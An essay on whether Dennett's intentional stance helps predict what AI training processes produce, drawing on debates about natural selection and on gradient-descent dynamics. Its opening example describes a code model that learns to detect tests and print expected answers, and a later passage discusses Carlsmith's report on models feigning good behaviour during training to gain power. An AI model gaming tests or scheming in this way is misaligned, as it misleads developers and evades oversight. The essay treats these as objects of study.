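# The intentional stance toward training processes and its predictive value

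## The intentional stance and what happens in a training run

People who train AI systems often talk about training as if it had aims. Suppose a company trains a model to write computer programs and scores each program with a set of automatic tests. By the end, the model writes programs that recognise the tests and print the expected answers without solving the problem. An engineer might say that "training found a way to cheat the test", which treats training as something that has a goal and chooses how to reach it. The engineer could also describe the same events without a goal, by saying that some programs got a high score and a fixed rule of arithmetic then changed the numbers inside the model, which made similar programs more likely. The question is whether treating training as pursuing goals lets anyone predict something about the resulting model that they could not predict from the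 account without goals, or could predict only with much more effort.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out the general form of this question half a century ago, and his example was a chess computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a person playing a game against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can use any of three strategies, which Dennett called stances. From the physical stance, the player starts from the state of the hardware and uses the laws of physics to follow the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor" in practice. The physical stance is most useful when something goes wrong, since it is the only one from which the player can predict that the computer will print nothing because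 it isn't plugged in.

From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware and predicts the machine's move by working through its program. The prediction is correct as long as the machine runs as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, the player also ignores the program, works out the best move for someone who wants to win and can see the board, and expects the machine to make that move.

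*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out this last strategy as a recipe. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. For the chess computer, the beliefs concern the rules and the position of the pieces, and the main desire is checkmate. The player concludes, for instance, that the computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook a few moves later as a result. The recipe often fails to single out one move, but perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the player can rule out most of them without reading the program.

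Predicting from the intentional stance takes less work than predicting from the design stance, but it requires assuming that the machine's design is optimal for its goal. Both kinds of prediction fail if the machine malfunctions. An intentional prediction also fails if the machine works exactly as designed but the design is a poor one for the goal.

The player doesn't have to decide whether the computer really has beliefs. Dennett pointed out that the calculation gives the same result whether one speaks of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". He regarded the choice of stance as practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written for AI safety researchers, therefore recommends that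 they stop debating whether a system "is" an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given the information at hand.

Two of Dennett's examples show that the intentional stance helps predict some things but not others. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, so one can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious path. Lightning has no mind and nobody designed it, yet the advice was usable. One could also call the lectern in a lecture hall a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay there and chose the desire to fit. Dennett concluded that anyone may adopt the stance, but that the facts about how well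 it then predicts are "perfectly objective", since the regularities it picks out, which he called real patterns, are either there or not. Training could resemble either the lightning or the lectern, and finding out which requires knowing what happens in a training run.

### One update at a time

The models discussed here are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a formula, called the loss, that compares the model's outputs with the training data and produces a single number, which is lower for better outputs. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that uses a particle detector's readings to distinguish electrons (labeled 0) from protons (labeled 1). Its loss is the squared difference between the label and the model's output, averaged over all the examples. A language model that learns to predict the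 next word uses a different formula, which gives a high loss when the model assigned a low probability to the word that came next.

Training changes the parameters so as to bring this number down. For each parameter, a computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured loss or reward into a change of parameters, and the simplest one, gradient descent, reads:

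new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The step size, or learning rate, is a small positive number that the developers pick. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compares the procedure to using a ball to find low ground in complete darkness. The ball's position stands for the parameters, and the height of the ground stands for the loss. One lets the ball roll a little, stops it, and repeats. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of a hollow, which may not be the lowest.

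A model with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the model multiply its input by *w*, and let the training data consist of one example: for the input 2, the right output is 6. The loss is then (6 − 2*w*)², and its slope is −4 × (6 − 2*w*). Start at *w* = 1. The model's output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the update gives

new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

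The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. A second update takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Every update removes 40 per cent of the remaining error in the output, and *w* approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

Hanada gives the general reason why the loss falls. To a first approximation, an update changes the loss by minus the step size times the square of the gradient, which is never positive. In the example, this is −0.05 × 256 = −12.8. The approximation leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. Here it adds back 2.56, so the real drop is 10.24. The remainder hardly matters when the step is small, but with a step size of 0.3, the same update sends *w* from 1 to 5.8, the output jumps to 11.6 and the loss nearly doubles, to 31.36. The computer has still applied the rule correctly, but the step size is too large to lower this loss.

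A real training run updates a vast number of parameters a vast number of times, and chance enters in two places. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes setting the initial parameters, typically at random, and then repeatedly drawing a small random batch of data and updating on it. Random initial values help because parameters that started out identical could keep receiving identical updates. They also mean that two runs on the same data can start from different values. An update that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the rest of the data.

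Often no one can write down the right output, but someone can score an output once it exists. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to increase a reward. They usually train large language models first on word prediction over a huge body of text and then with reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability for every possible response. Training aims to increase the expected reward, which is the average over prompts and over the responses that the model itself generates. In REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, the model produces some responses, the reward function scores them, and the optimizer shifts the parameters in the direction that makes each response more probable, in proportion to its reward. OpenAI's teaching page *Vanilla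 Policy Gradient* describes the idea as to "push up the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return", where return is the total reward that follows.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and a single parameter sets the logarithm of the odds between them. If the correct response has a probability of 0.2, one update using the exact gradient and a step size of 1 raises it to about 0.23. If the correct response starts at a probability of 0.001, the gradient is about 160 times smaller. The situation is worse in practice, because the optimizer has to estimate the gradient from the responses the model happens to produce. With right-or-wrong rewards, as Huang and colleagues note, the estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. At a probability of 0.001, about one in a hundred batches of ten responses will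 contain a correct one.

### The training process and the trained model

The training process is this whole procedure, made up of the data, the loss or reward, and the optimizer. The trained model is the network with the parameters it has when the updates end. The training process uses data to turn one set of parameters into another, whereas the trained model takes in a photograph or a question and produces a label or an answer. The model can go on doing this with its parameters fixed and no loss being computed. The two are easy to confuse because the process acts on the model throughout training and, in reinforcement learning, draws its data from the model's own responses.

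"It wants to pass the test" can be a remark about the training process, in which case it concerns how the parameters will change, or about the trained model, in which case it concerns how the model will act on inputs it hasn't seen. One remark can be true when the other is false. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper makes much the same point about image classification networks, which training has optimized to make fewer errors but which generally do no optimization of their own.

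Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches among parameter settings, but they say they generally think of it as "a straightforward optimization algorithm" rather than an intelligent agent that chooses what to create. Yet when they introduce the algorithm, they describe gradient descent as a process "with the goal of creating a model" for some task, which shows that the language of goals comes naturally even to writers who are watching for it.

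Other researchers have applied the intentional stance to the trained model. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) explicitly adopt it towards systems trained by reinforcement learning. They grant that the goal is "a kind of fiction" once the developers have frozen the parameters and the system no longer receives any reward. But they argue that the fiction predicts the system's behaviour, because the system still acts as if it were optimizing the reward it had in training. This argument concerns the model's behaviour after training and leaves open whether the training process is itself worth treating as an agent.

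### Two descriptions of one run

We can describe a training process mechanistically or by attributing a goal to it. The mechanistic description consists of the update rule, the starting parameters and the data, and we make predictions from it by working out what the rule does. This is closest to Dennett's design stance, since it follows the program's instructions and ignores the electronics of the chips. The goal-based description treats training as wanting lower loss or more reward, and we make predictions from it by asking what would serve that goal.

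The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes training in both intentional and mechanical terms in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. He asks whether gradient descent can "notice" the benefits of turning a model into such a schemer, putting the word in quotation marks, and then explains what noticing would involve. The gradient reflects roughly how much the reward would change if the parameters changed by tiny amounts, so gradient descent cannot "notice" a benefit that no tiny change brings any nearer.

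Which description is simpler depends on the system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets aside the design stance and compares mechanical and intentional descriptions of three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws give directly. A thermostat's mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as its intentional one, "keep the room near the set temperature". For the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the mechanical description is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the intentional one, "it wants to win at the game of go", takes one line.

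Training does not fit neatly beside any of the three. Its update rule is as short as any of Newton's laws, and the formula for the loss is often short as well. The difficulty lies in the data and the computation, since following the rule exactly through a large network means carrying out the training run. In the one-parameter model, someone who says "it wants lower loss" can name the end point, *w* = 3, without computing a single update. Someone who follows the rule has to do the arithmetic, and after ten updates gets 2.988, but also learns how fast *w* approaches 3 and that it never gets there with a step size of 0.3, neither of which can be worked out from "it wants lower loss" alone.

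The same contrast applies to the engineer's remark about the cheated test. If we treat training as wanting a high score, and printing the expected answers is an easier way to get one than solving the problem, then we should expect, even before the run begins, that the finished model will print them. The mechanistic description focuses instead on how often the model produces a program that prints the expected answers, both at the start and as training changes it. If no such program ever appears in a batch, no update will be based on its high score.

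## Natural selection treated as an agent: the earlier debate

Biologists and philosophers debated whether to treat natural selection as an agent long before anyone asked the same about training. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common over generations. It does not plan, yet it produces wings and eyes, and biologists often describe it as if it had solved a problem. They have had decades to find out when this way of talking leads to correct predictions.

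### Mother Nature and the broken wing

When a predator approaches, some ground-nesting birds flutter away from the nest as though they had a broken wing. The predator follows the seemingly injured bird, and the chicks survive. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, used this display to ask who understands the trick. He wrote out the reasoning a real deceiver would need: the predator will soon find the chicks unless distracted, it would chase an adult it expected to catch, and it would expect to catch one that couldn't fly. Dennett thought it very unlikely that any bird reasons like this. He thought it more realistic that the bird sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do a "silly broken-wing dance".

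The reasoning still explains something, because the display evolved through its power to deceive. If the bird didn't recognise that power, who did? Dennett answered, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He used the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons that explain a design although neither the organism nor any designer ever had them in mind. If an animal is too simple to have the reason for its own clever behaviour in mind, Dennett advises biologists to attribute the reason to the evolving lineage instead, which amounts to taking the intentional stance towards selection.

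He also gave an example of a prediction. Some moths and butterflies have wing spots that look like eyes and deceive birds. Where the local predators are bats and not birds, we should not expect moths with eye spots, because bats can barely see them. A biologist can predict this without knowing anything about moth genetics.

William Benzon, in New Savanna's *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015), accepts Dennett's examples but objects to the term "free-floating rationale". A bird can deceive without knowing it, just as a rock can be hard without knowing it. For Benzon, the rationale is an idea in the observer's mind that corresponds to a pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact, and Dennett's term turns it into an extra object. This objection doesn't affect the prediction about moths, which depends only on the pattern. Von Bülow, in *Natural Selection and Dennett's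 Stances* (2014), objects more narrowly that Mother Nature's "beliefs" add nothing to the account.

Dennett later conceded how little the stance guarantees. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he held that explaining a trait by what selection favoured and explaining an action by what a person wanted are the same kind of explanation, applied on very different time scales. But he agreed with the biologist Richard Lewontin that no principle assures an optimal result. A useful variant will spread if it arises, but its usefulness doesn't make it more likely to arise. A critic had written that optimality principles predict how snails will evolve in response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett replied that the optimal traits will emerge or they won't, and that if they don't, the snails may die out and take the parasite with them. This reply doesn't rule out any outcome for the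 snails. The stance can predict only which variants will spread if they arise.

### Evolved organisms and the process that shaped them

Talk of Mother Nature can confuse two kinds of agential thinking, which the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Wilson's review of the book, type 1 treats the products of selection as agents. A biologist might say, for example, that a cactus has the goal of surviving and uses spines as its strategy against animals that eat it. Type 2 treats selection itself as an agent, as when someone says that Mother Nature gave the cactus spines to protect it.

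Okasha accepts type 1 thinking where the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal. That goal is normally the organism's own fitness, roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Some flowering plants lack this unity in one respect, because they carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile. The sterility helps those genes spread, but we cannot think of it as a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that few if any organisms are wholly free of such internal conflicts, and that we still treat people as agents even though their motives conflict.

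Okasha wants biologists to give up type 2 thinking, though not because selection has no mind, since a cactus has none either. Veit (2021) reports in *Agential thinking* that Okasha worries the image of Mother Nature reinforces a mistaken belief that selection is a directed process leading to ever-higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. In another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Jonathan Birch explains that the technical reason this belief is mistaken is that selection reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions.

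### Whether the habit misleads biologists

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had already attacked agential thinking in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, calling it "something of a trap". He granted that it helps in some contexts, but he thought that people who start to see little agents with agendas find it hard to stop, and are then dissatisfied with any explanation that lacks one.

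In *Agents and acacias*, Godfrey-Smith (2011) accepts selection, adaptation and optimality, and objects only to picturing evolution as a contest between agents pursuing goals. His example comes from a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In the model, simple organisms can release a chemical that helps others but lowers their own fitness. Gene variant A makes the chemical in one way and variant B in another, and any organism with both dies. If carriers of A always interact with carriers of B, while organisms that make no chemical interact only with each other, both A and B will spread, even though the help that A's carriers give never reaches another carrier of A. Someone looking for a selfish gene that benefits from the help it gives will find none, and will wrongly expect the helping to disappear. Godfrey-Smith argues that calling A and B partners after the fact adds nothing true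 to the statement that they meet and that each benefits the other.

Dennett was not persuaded, and in *Homunculi Rule* (2011), his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, he wrote that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists misled by agential thinking but had found none. He also pointed out agential language in Godfrey-Smith's own writing, including "reproductive interests" and "dealing with this problem". Godfrey-Smith conceded those two examples but said that Dennett's others were ordinary causal description.

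Veit offers cases from microbiology to support agential thinking, which he defines as modelling an entity or process "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". In a beaker of broth, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* soon produces mutants that make a glue, which holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Other mutants then arise that live in the mat without making glue, and they multiply until it collapses. Biologists called these mutants cheats, which suggests that a successful group would have to suppress them. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed instead that the cheats could act as seeds, because they can leave the mat and found a new one. When Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea, groups with a life cycle that used cheats reached higher fitness than groups under a regime that purged them.

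His other case is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose starving swarms build fruiting bodies in which only some cells survive as spores. One strain could form viable spores only by exploiting others. In the laboratory it ruined the cooperating population, then mutated into a new type that no longer needed a host and dominated its competitors. The biologist Corina Tarnita concluded from such cases that her colleagues should replace "cooperators" and "cheats" with neutral terms such as "producers" and "non-producers".

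These examples are too weak for Veit's argument. They suggest that a loaded word made a good hypothesis harder to think of, but nobody can say how much sooner biologists would have thought of it without the word. Veit grants that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking of cells as agents at all. Both cases concern the behaviour of organisms, so they bear on type 1 thinking and provide little evidence about personifying natural selection as Mother Nature.

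In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2019) defends the practice. He points out that all models contain fictions, such as the fractional rabbits in equations for population growth. He argues that the fiction of an agent with a goal is useful because a trait can be optimal only relative to some goal, and because people often easily solve a logical problem about agents after the same problem stumped them in abstract form. Biologists can then derive a prediction from the optimum without believing that any real trait has reached it. Veit replies that agential thinking works where biologists have already identified what selection acts on, and that neutral language would work equally well in those cases. They disagree about the record of predictions, which includes at least one famous success and one famous failure.

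### Sons and daughters

Most animals with separate sexes produce about as many males as females, although one male can often father the young of many females. R. A. Fisher explained why in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). His argument is easy to state if we treat each mother as an agent who wants as many grandchildren as possible. Suppose that a population has 20 males and 80 females, and that the next generation will number 400. Each of the 400 has one father and one mother, so the average male has 20 offspring and the average female has 5. A mother therefore gets four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter, and any heritable tendency to have sons will spread. As males become more common, the advantage of having sons shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If a son takes more resources to raise than a daughter, the sex ratio stabilizes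 when parents devote equal total resources to each sex.

W. D. Hamilton saw in 1967 that this result depends on sons competing for mates across the whole population. In many small parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the young mate with each other there, and only the mated daughters fly away. A mother's sons then compete largely with their own brothers. If *n* mothers share a place, Hamilton's prediction is

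share of sons = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*

The formula gives 25 per cent sons for two mothers, 37.5 per cent for four and 45 per cent for ten, approaching Fisher's 50 per cent as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with their sisters.

We can check the case of two mothers by hand. Suppose each lays 100 eggs, and a mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If both have 25 sons, each has 75 daughters, and her sons mate with half of the 150 females, so she scores 150. If one switches to 50 sons while the other keeps 25, she has 50 daughters and her sons mate with two thirds of the 125 females, so she scores about 133. If she switches to 10 sons, she scores about 137. Neither mother can raise her score by changing only her own number of sons.

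Wasps are well suited to testing the theory because a mother controls each offspring's sex by fertilising the egg or not. Their unusual inheritance slightly lowers the predicted share of sons, to about 21 per cent for two mothers. John Werren studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, and found that the share of sons was small when a female laid alone and rose towards a half as more females laid together. Allen Herre found the same trend in fig wasps. The species he studied came closest to the predicted ratio in the situations they encountered most often.

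This is a strong result for agential thinking, since one assumption about who wants what yields a different number for each value of *n*, and a biologist can calculate them all without knowing which genes are involved. The calculation does require correct information about where the wasps mate. Because the agent is the mother, this is a success for type 1. Guessing that Mother Nature wants as many wasps as possible would have given the wrong ratio. If both mothers had only 10 sons, each would score 180 instead of 150, and more daughters would fly off to found new broods. But a mother who then switched to 25 sons would score about 193, so the tendency to have more sons would spread until the population reached the ratio that gives each mother 150.

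### The good of the species

Many biologists once made the kind of guess that fails for the wasps. The best-known case is V. C. Wynne-Edwards's *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), which proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. On this view, birds gather in large flocks partly to gauge how numerous they are. We would expect such restraint if selection were an agent that looked after species.

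George Williams argued against explaining traits by their benefit to the group in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Restraint may help a group, but the individuals within it that don't hold back leave more offspring. If restrained animals leave two surviving young each and unrestrained ones leave three, an unrestrained type that starts at 1 per cent of the population reaches about 37 per cent after ten generations and 97 per cent after twenty. Groups of restrained animals might outlast the others, but groups are replaced much more slowly than individuals are, so Williams expected competition within the group to win in nearly all cases. He advised biologists not to credit a trait with benefiting a group when benefits to individuals would explain it. In his example, a herd of deer can be fast because each deer is fast, without the herd itself being designed for speed. He also used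 sex ratios as a test. A species that needed to grow quickly would do best with a large majority of females, yet the numbers were close to equal in the well-studied species he considered.

Michael Wade tested selection between groups directly in the 1970s. He founded laboratory populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* with 16 adults each and counted the adults after 37 days. He took the founders of the next round from the most populous groups in one treatment and from the least populous in another. In the control treatment, every group founded one successor, which left only selection among the individuals within groups. After nine rounds, the control populations had shrunk from over 200 adults to about 50, a decline Wade attributed to individual selection.

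Selection between groups also worked, and faster than Williams's argument might suggest. Within three or four rounds, the treatments differed widely in population size. So group selection can be powerful when an experimenter decides which groups reproduce. The rate at which the beetles ate each other's young had also changed, so selection did not act only through restraint. Someone who reasoned from "selection wants small populations" might have predicted the size correctly without predicting the change in cannibalism.

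In Gardner's work, a group counts as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. Hamilton's wasps fit this well. When a brood has one mother, it contains no rival families, and the sex ratio that evolves is the one that produces the most daughters. When there are many mothers, rivalry between families pushes the proportion of males up to a half. The intentional stance alone would not have shown Wynne-Edwards that he had picked the wrong beneficiary. Williams and Hamilton found the right one by working out which variants would spread, and they could then state their result in terms of agents too. Godfrey-Smith grants that they developed the gene's-eye view, which treats genes as the agents, as an antidote to naive group selection, but thinks it then took on an illicit power of its own. In his review, Dennett answered that Godfrey-Smith had yet to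 show this.

### Why no general theorem says that selection maximizes fitness

A proof that selection always raises fitness as far as possible would make it safe to treat selection as an agent, even in cases nobody had checked. Okasha examined several candidates for such a proof, including Sewall Wright's image of populations climbing a landscape of fitness peaks, a theorem by Fisher, and Alan Grafen's more recent work. According to Wilson, Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim and concluded that biologists must use evidence from actual cases to defend the assumption that traits are well adapted.

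Fisher's "fundamental theorem" comes closest. In modern readings, it concerns the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly by changing gene frequencies, with the genes' effects and the environment held fixed. This part equals the variance in fitness that genes contribute additively, so it is never negative. But the environment does not stay fixed, and each wasp mother's environment includes the other mothers. As the share of sons rises from 10 to 25 per cent, selection favours mothers with more sons at every stage, while the growing number of rival sons makes things worse for all mothers, and the average score falls from 180 to 150. Gardner thinks critics look for the wrong thing in the theorem. In his view, it identifies the individual organism as the agent and specifies the agent's goal, but was never meant to show that organisms reach that goal.

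Inheritance can keep selection from maximizing fitness even when fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are fitter than people with none, but two copies cause severe disease. When both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children have one copy. Selection therefore cannot produce a population in which everybody has the fittest combination.

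It can also be unclear which quantity selection would be maximizing. Birch discusses an example, due to the economist Arthur Robson, in which organisms of type A have either 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and those of type B have either 1 or 8. An individual that wanted more offspring would choose to be type A. But suppose that one coin toss, such as a good or bad summer, decides the outcome for all A-types, while each B-type gets its own toss. The B-types then average 4.5 offspring in every generation. The A-types multiply by 9 in good years and by 1 in bad ones, which is a long-run factor of 3 a year. After five good and five bad years, one A-type has 59,049 descendants and one B-type has about 3.4 million. Selection favours type B, although each B-type individual has fewer expected offspring. Assuming that "selection wants more offspring" therefore leads to the wrong prediction,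 unless one already knows to multiply across generations instead of averaging within one.

### What carries over to training

Okasha's distinction also applies to machine learning, where the trained model is the product, like the wasp, and the training process corresponds to selection. The successful sex-ratio predictions came from treating the wasp as the agent, so they only indirectly support treating the training process as one.

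Unlike natural selection, training has an objective that somebody wrote down. Biologists had to work out whether selection favours what is good for the species, the organism or the gene, and many of them got it wrong for years. Developers can read the formula for the loss. The formula even specifies which kind of average to take, and the example of the two coin tosses shows that this choice is decisive in evolution. People can still make a related mistake by replacing the written formula with the purpose behind it. Suppose a company wants a model to solve programming problems, but the reward only counts passed tests. Someone who expects the model to solve the problems because the company wanted it to is relying on a goal that the updates do not respond to, as Wynne-Edwards did when he explained behaviour by the good of the group.

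The written objective also removes one obstacle to a maximization theorem. On fixed training data, the loss depends on the model's parameters and not on how many models of other kinds exist. Hanada's approximation for gradient descent resembles Fisher's theorem in that the main term is a square and can only lower the loss. But developers can make the remainder as small as they like relative to the main term by taking smaller steps. Slower evolution would not help the wasps, because conditions worsen in proportion to the change in the sex ratio, however gradual the change. Training can lose this advantage when two models train against each other, since an update to one changes what counts as good play for the other. Even with a fixed loss, gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, which is also a weakness of Wright's landscape.

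The analogy between training and natural selection holds only in part for the supply of variants. Mutation does not favour helpful changes, but the gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter to lower the loss, so gradient descent on labelled examples doesn't have to wait for a better model to arise by chance. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the model has to produce a response before the reward can make that response more probable. Dennett's conditional about useful variants therefore applies to it almost unchanged.

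## What "training wants lower loss" attributes

The sentence "training wants lower loss" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different predictions.

On the step reading, "training wants lower loss" means that each update tends to lower the measured loss. A plot of the loss after every update should then mostly go down. A run in which updates raise the loss about as often as they lower it would refute the claim, but an occasional rise doesn't. The claim implies nothing about how low the loss will get.

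On the end-state reading, training ends with about the lowest loss the model can reach. People rely on this reading when they predict the finished model without considering the course of training, for example when they expect a model to print the expected answers because that is the easiest way to a high score. The reading is hard to confirm because nobody knows the lowest loss a large network can reach. Finding other settings that give the same network a much lower final loss on the same training data would refute it. If many different models would reach the same lowest loss, we can't use the reading to predict which of them training will produce.

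On the any-means reading, which is the strongest, training lowers the loss by any available route, including changing the data or the measurement. A student who wants a good mark by any means might study or might swap the exam for an easier one. If training wanted low loss in this sense, a model whose outputs influenced its later training data should come to make that data easier to predict, whether or not the gradient pointed that way. Experimenters have found available routes that training does not take, and even one is enough to refute this reading.

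The end-state reading doesn't depend on the step reading, since the loss could rise at many updates and still finish near its minimum.

### Steps that are too long

The step reading can fail even for a very simple loss. Let the model have one parameter, θ, and let the loss be

L = ½θ²

This is lowest at θ = 0, and the gradient at any point is θ itself. With a step size of 2.5, an update gives

new θ = θ − 2.5θ = −1.5θ

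Starting from 1, θ goes to −1.5 and then to 2.25, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125 to 2.53. Each update moves θ in the right direction but overshoots zero and lands on a steeper part of the opposite slope, so the next update overshoots by more. A person who wanted a lower loss would try a shorter step after the first failure, but gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps overshooting.

The maximum step size depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature *a*, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − step size × *a*. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the step size must be less than 2/*a*. In the example, *a* is 1 and the limit is 2. The earlier model that multiplied its input by *w* had a curvature of 8, so its limit was 0.25, which is why a step size of 0.05 worked and 0.3 did not.

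### The edge of stability

A real network's curvature varies by direction, and the direction with the largest curvature sets the limit. Many theoretical analyses assumed that training works because the curvature stays below this limit throughout. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that it usually doesn't. They computed every update from the whole training set, which removes the noise from random batches, and tracked the largest curvature, which they called the sharpness. It tended to rise until it reached 2 divided by the step size.

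In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the swings grew. The loss spiked after about 215 updates, but it didn't keep rising forever as it would in a bowl. It came down again and continued to fall over hundreds of updates, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed close to its limit. They named this regime the edge of stability. Developers could avoid it by taking smaller steps, but training would take longer. In one comparison, a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit needed 3,700 updates, while a larger one needed 1,000.

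The same paper describes gradient descent at the edge of stability as "trying" to increase the sharpness while something holds it back. To show this, the authors trained with a limit of 200, then raised the limit to 300 by cutting the step size after 6,000 updates. The sharpness began to climb at once and stopped at the new limit. The description fitted the result, but we could not have derived it from "training wants lower loss", because sharpness is not in the formula for the loss and the authors said they did not know why it rises. The tendency also has an exception, since the sharpness typically drops near the end of training with the loss that developers normally use for classification.

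A loss with two parameters shows why the swings stop growing. Let L = ½*yx*², so that *y* is the curvature in the *x* direction, and let the step size be 1, which makes the limit on curvature 2. Start at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 2.1. If *y* were fixed, every update would make the swing in *x* 10 per cent larger. But the gradient for *y* is ½*x*², which is positive whenever *x* is not zero, so each update also lowers *y*, and by more when the swings are larger. The first update raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.299 and lowers *y* to 1.975, just under the limit. The next two reduce the loss to 0.262 and then 0.164.

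Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a theory of the whole path. They averaged out the swings and derived an equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path. The parameters move as if bouncing between the walls of a valley while their average position moves along the floor. The loss on the walls is higher than on the floor and goes up and down, but they proved that the loss along the central flow never rises. They also proved that it falls no faster than it would if training followed the gradient in infinitely small steps from the same point, because part of the gradient leads towards regions too sharp for the step size. Their derivation was informal, but the equation's predictions closely matched the smoothed paths of several kinds of network. The theory covers only training on the full data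 set and becomes less accurate as the step size grows.

Developers of language models use small random batches and more elaborate optimizers. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. They found the edge of stability in many of them, but not after a large enough cut in the step size or with small batches. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) disagree about small batches. When they trained a 150-million-parameter model, most of training was within a factor of two of a stability limit at every batch size they tried. They suggest that the tests by Cai and colleagues used too little text to reveal the instability with small batches.

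These results support only a weaker step reading, that training usually lowers the loss over a stretch long enough to average out the swings. They also include a counterexample to the end-state reading. When Cai and colleagues raised the step size far above the best range, to about ten times the estimated limit in one case, training continued but finished with a higher loss than the same kind of model reached with smaller steps.

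### Von Bülow's case against beliefs

None of this yet requires the word "wants". Dennett's recipe involves attributing beliefs as well as desires, and von Bülow's argument against attributing beliefs to Mother Nature applies almost as directly to training.

His first premise is that a belief belongs in an explanation only if it could be false. A driver who wants to stop may press the clutch because he mistakes it for the brake. We cannot explain this by his desire and the position of the pedals alone, so we have to mention what he believed. If he could never be mistaken, his desire and the position of the pedals would be enough.

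The second premise is that selection has no stable false beliefs. Suppose we say that Mother Nature "believes" that good eyesight helps animals survive, meaning that she lets keen-eyed animals live longer. This belief would be false if they lived longer only by accident, for example because lightning hit the others. That can easily happen with a few animals and conceivably with hundreds, but hardly with great numbers over many generations. Mother Nature can therefore have false "hunches", in von Bülow's word, but the beliefs that show up in lasting changes to a population will be true.

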